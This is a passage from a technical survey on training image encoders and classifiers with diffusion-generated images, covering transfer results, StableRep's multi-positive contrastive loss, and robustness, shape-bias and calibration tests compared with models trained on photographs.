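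Sariyildiz and colleagues did this for ten datasets, including aircraft models, textures, flowers, food and satellite images. The encoder trained on images they generated from ImageNet-1K class definitions averaged 68.4%, compared with 65.7% and 66.5% for two encoders trained on ImageNet's photographs and 16.6% for an untrained network. The generated images gave the best result on seven of the ten datasets. Photographs gave better results on pets (93.0% against 88.7%), perhaps because 120 of ImageNet's classes are dog breeds, and slightly better results on scenes and on one of two large sets of plant and animal species.

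The encoders differed in their training recipes as well as their images, so this does not show that generated images are better for learning features. Sariyildiz and colleagues used the same recipe for both kinds of images on ImageNet-100, and the generated set had to be ten times as large before it beat the photographs. Fan and colleagues also used one recipe for both and tested on 15 datasets. Models trained on photographs averaged 77.2%, and those trained on the best Stable Diffusion set averaged 75.8%.

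Still, a gap of one or two points is much smaller than the gap of about 20 points between the same classifiers on ImageNet-V2. The encoder evidently learns almost as much from generated images as from photographs, even when the complete classifier does badly.

### Why features transfer when the classifier does not

A classifier computes features $f(x)$ from an image $x$ and compares them with one vector of weights $w_y$ per class:

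$$\hat y = \arg\max_y \; w_y^\top f(x)$$

To classify photographs correctly, a network needs features that distinguish the classes and final-layer weights that match where photographs of each class lie in feature space. Training on generated images can spoil these weights while leaving the features useful. For example, suppose every image generated for "papillon", a dog breed, shows a butterfly. The network still learns to recognise butterflies, and it learns about dogs from the other breeds, but it labels butterflies as papillons. A linear probe repairs such errors by replacing the final-layer weights with new ones learned from correctly labelled photographs. This also corrects for any difference between generated images and photographs that shifts all the photographs of a class in the same direction in feature space.

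Sariyildiz and colleagues tested this repair on ImageNet itself. The classifier trained on generated images got 42.9% with its original last layer, and 70.4% when they kept its encoder and trained a new last layer on ImageNet's photographs. The standard encoder trained on photographs got 75.8%, so most of the gap was in the last layer. The gain varies between experiments. In the layer-freezing tests on ImageNet-100 described in the previous section, retraining the last layer alone gained eight points.

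The gap also shrank for classes less like ImageNet's. Sariyildiz and colleagues used five further sets of 1,000 classes each, ordered by their distance in meaning from the ImageNet classes. The encoder trained on generated images was 2.1 points behind the standard encoder on the nearest set and 0.4 points ahead on the farthest. An encoder trained on photographs probably learns some details that help only with ImageNet's classes. In line with this, its features became more redundant than those learned from generated images as the test data moved away from ImageNet, meaning that more of them carried the same information.

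Encoders trained on images made with only five denoising steps transferred surprisingly well, even though the images were still full of noise. Sariyildiz and colleagues relate this to earlier findings that networks can learn general features from fractals.

### StableRep

If labels are the weak point, a natural step is to train without them. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2023) did this in *StableRep*, using images that Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated from captions in large web collections. Their method uses several different images for the same caption, which a collection of photographs rarely offers.

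They generated ten images per caption and drew six of them for each training batch. The network has to recognise which images share a caption. For an image with features $a$ and other images in the batch with features $b_1,\dots,b_K$, it computes how well each one matches:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(a\cdot b_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(a\cdot b_j/\tau)}$$

The constant $\tau$ controls how sharply the values $q_i$ favour the closest match. The target $p_i$ spreads the probability evenly over the other images with the same caption and is 0 for the rest. With six images per caption, each image has five partners, each with a target of 0.2. Training minimises the cross-entropy $-\sum_i p_i \log q_i$, which pulls images with the same caption together and pushes them away from the rest of the batch, some 8,000 images.

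The table shows linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet after training on images for the captions in CC12M, a collection of about 10 million image-text pairs. SimCLR is an older method that matches two crops of the same image.

| Method | Original web images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 61.5% | 63.7% |
| CLIP | 70.3% | 67.8% |
| StableRep | – | 73.5% |

The best StableRep encoder reached 76.7%, compared with 74.3% for SimCLR when Tian and colleagues trained it on ImageNet's own photographs. The 76.7% still depends on those photographs because the last layer learned from ImageNet's labelled training set, so it is comparable to the 70.4% above and not to the 42.9%. It also does not show that each generated image is more useful for training than a photograph, since much of the gain comes from having several images per caption.

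The best guidance scales were also higher than for classifiers, at about 8 for SimCLR and 6 for a method that fills in hidden parts of images, compared with about 2 for training classifiers. Millions of different captions already supply variety, so the images can follow them more closely, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because Fan and colleagues also used web captions and found that CLIP learned best from images generated at a scale of 1.5.

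Training on a mix of original and generated images can again work better than training on one kind alone. Fan and colleagues trained CLIP on either the original or the generated image for each caption, picked at random. With 1 million captions, average accuracy on 15 other tasks, without any further training, rose from 9.9% to 16.5%. With 371 million captions, it rose only from 65.7% to 66.1%.

### Noise and adversarial images

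Accuracy and transfer tests don't measure how a network handles damaged images or whether it is unsure when it should be. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues, 2024) tested both in four networks trained on generated images. The four were the ResNet-50 of Sariyildiz and colleagues; a ViT-B that Fan and colleagues had trained on 16 million images generated from class names; SynCLR, which learned without labels from 600 million generated images; and a CLIP model trained on 371 million.

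The noise test applies blur, snow, fog, compression and similar damage to photographs. The adversarial test changes each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range, too little for people to see, in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. For both tests, the table shows how much of its original accuracy each network kept. The MoCo-v3 method learns from photographs without labels.

| Network | Trained on | Accuracy | Kept under noise | Kept under attack |
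|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Photographs | 80.1% | 66% | 34% |
| ResNet-50 | Generated images | 42.9% | 34% | 5% |
| ViT-B | Photographs | 76.8% | 70% | 36% |
| ViT-B | Generated images | 51.0% | 50% | 17% |
| MoCo-v3 | Photographs | 76.7% | 71% | 17% |
| SynCLR | Generated images | 80.5% | 62% | 9% |
| CLIP | Web images | 68.3% | 67% | 13% |
| CLIP | Generated images | 55.1% | 43% | 4% |

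In every pair, the network trained on generated images lost a larger share of its accuracy. Weak classifiers may lose more because more of their answers are correct by only a small margin, but SynCLR lost a larger share than MoCo-v3 despite its higher accuracy. Bansal and Grover found the same weakness in classifiers trained only on their generated images. These classifiers got 3.3% on heavily damaged photographs, compared with 20.5% for those trained on photographs and 21.75% for those trained on both.

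Singh and colleagues suggest that real photographs already contain blur, noise and compression, while generated images are clean. Their comparison of prompts supports this. The ViT-B trained on 16 million images kept 42% of its accuracy under noise when the prompts were class names, 44% when they were captions and 54% when they were the 80 templates, several of which specify a blurry, pixelated, low-resolution or "jpeg corrupted" photo.

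### Shape, background and confidence

These networks look better than those trained on photographs in some respects, including their reliance on shape. One test measures this with about 1,200 images in which shape and texture point to different classes, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Singh and colleagues found that the ViT-B trained on generated images relied on shape more than any of the supervised or self-supervised networks trained on photographs. On a scale where 1 means always classifying by shape, its score rose from 0.56 to 0.69 with the 80 templates. The templates include drawings and origami figures, which lack an object's usual texture, so a classifier trained on them has to use the outline.

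Singh and colleagues suspect that generated textures may also be too uniform to be very useful. This agrees with Adamkiewicz and colleagues' finding that generated images fall furthest behind photographs on texture. Earlier research had linked a preference for shape with resistance to noise, but the networks here prefer shape and still handle noise poorly.

Another test compares accuracy on objects moved onto a background from a different class with accuracy on objects moved onto a new background from the same class. For the ViT-B, the difference was smaller after training on generated images (5.4 points) than after training on photographs (7.9 points), but for the ResNet-50 it was larger (8.5 points compared with 5.7).

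Calibration is the agreement between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. If a classifier is 90% confident about each of 100 images and gets 60 right, it is overconfident by 30 points. The expected calibration error sorts all predictions into $M$ groups $B_m$ by confidence (Singh and colleagues used 20) and averages these gaps over the $n$ images:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

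For the ViT-B trained on 16 million images generated from class names, the error was 0.28. With captions as prompts, it was 0.16. Images generated from class names tend to be easy and similar, so the classifier probably learns to make high-confidence predictions and keeps making them on harder photographs.

A related test measures whether the classifier is less confident about photographs of things outside ImageNet's classes. The usual score is the probability that the classifier is more confident about a random ImageNet photograph than about a random outside one, so guessing gives 0.5. The ViT-B scored 0.84 after training on photographs and 0.74 after training on generated images. SynCLR scored 0.88, about the same as MoCo-v3's 0.87.

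The fairest comparison is again between models with similar accuracy. Singh and colleagues tested the CLIP models from the scaling experiments at several sizes, and three of these models have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet.

| Measure | 64 million captions, web images | 64 million captions, both kinds | 371 million captions, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55% | 56% | 55% |
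| Kept under noise | 44% | 46% | 31% |
| Kept under attack | 9% | 9% | 4% |
| Score for relying on shape | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Loss from a misleading background | 7.3 points | 7.3 points | 5.3 points |
| Calibration error | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

At equal accuracy, models trained on generated images were better calibrated, relied more on shape and depended less on the background than models trained on web images. However, they were only about half as resistant to adversarial attacks and clearly less resistant to noise. Training on both kinds of image gave the better calibration while keeping the resistance of models trained on web images.

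These tests concern objects, and good results on them do not rule out bias against groups of people. Sariyildiz and colleagues warn that a generator can repeat and strengthen the stereotypes in its web training data. With Stable Diffusion's safety filter turned off, they found partial nudity in some images for "sarong". Adding the WordNet definition made this worse, apparently because the definition mentions the body. They also found nudity in images that combined "ski mask" with certain backgrounds. A classifier trained on such images learns these associations along with the class.
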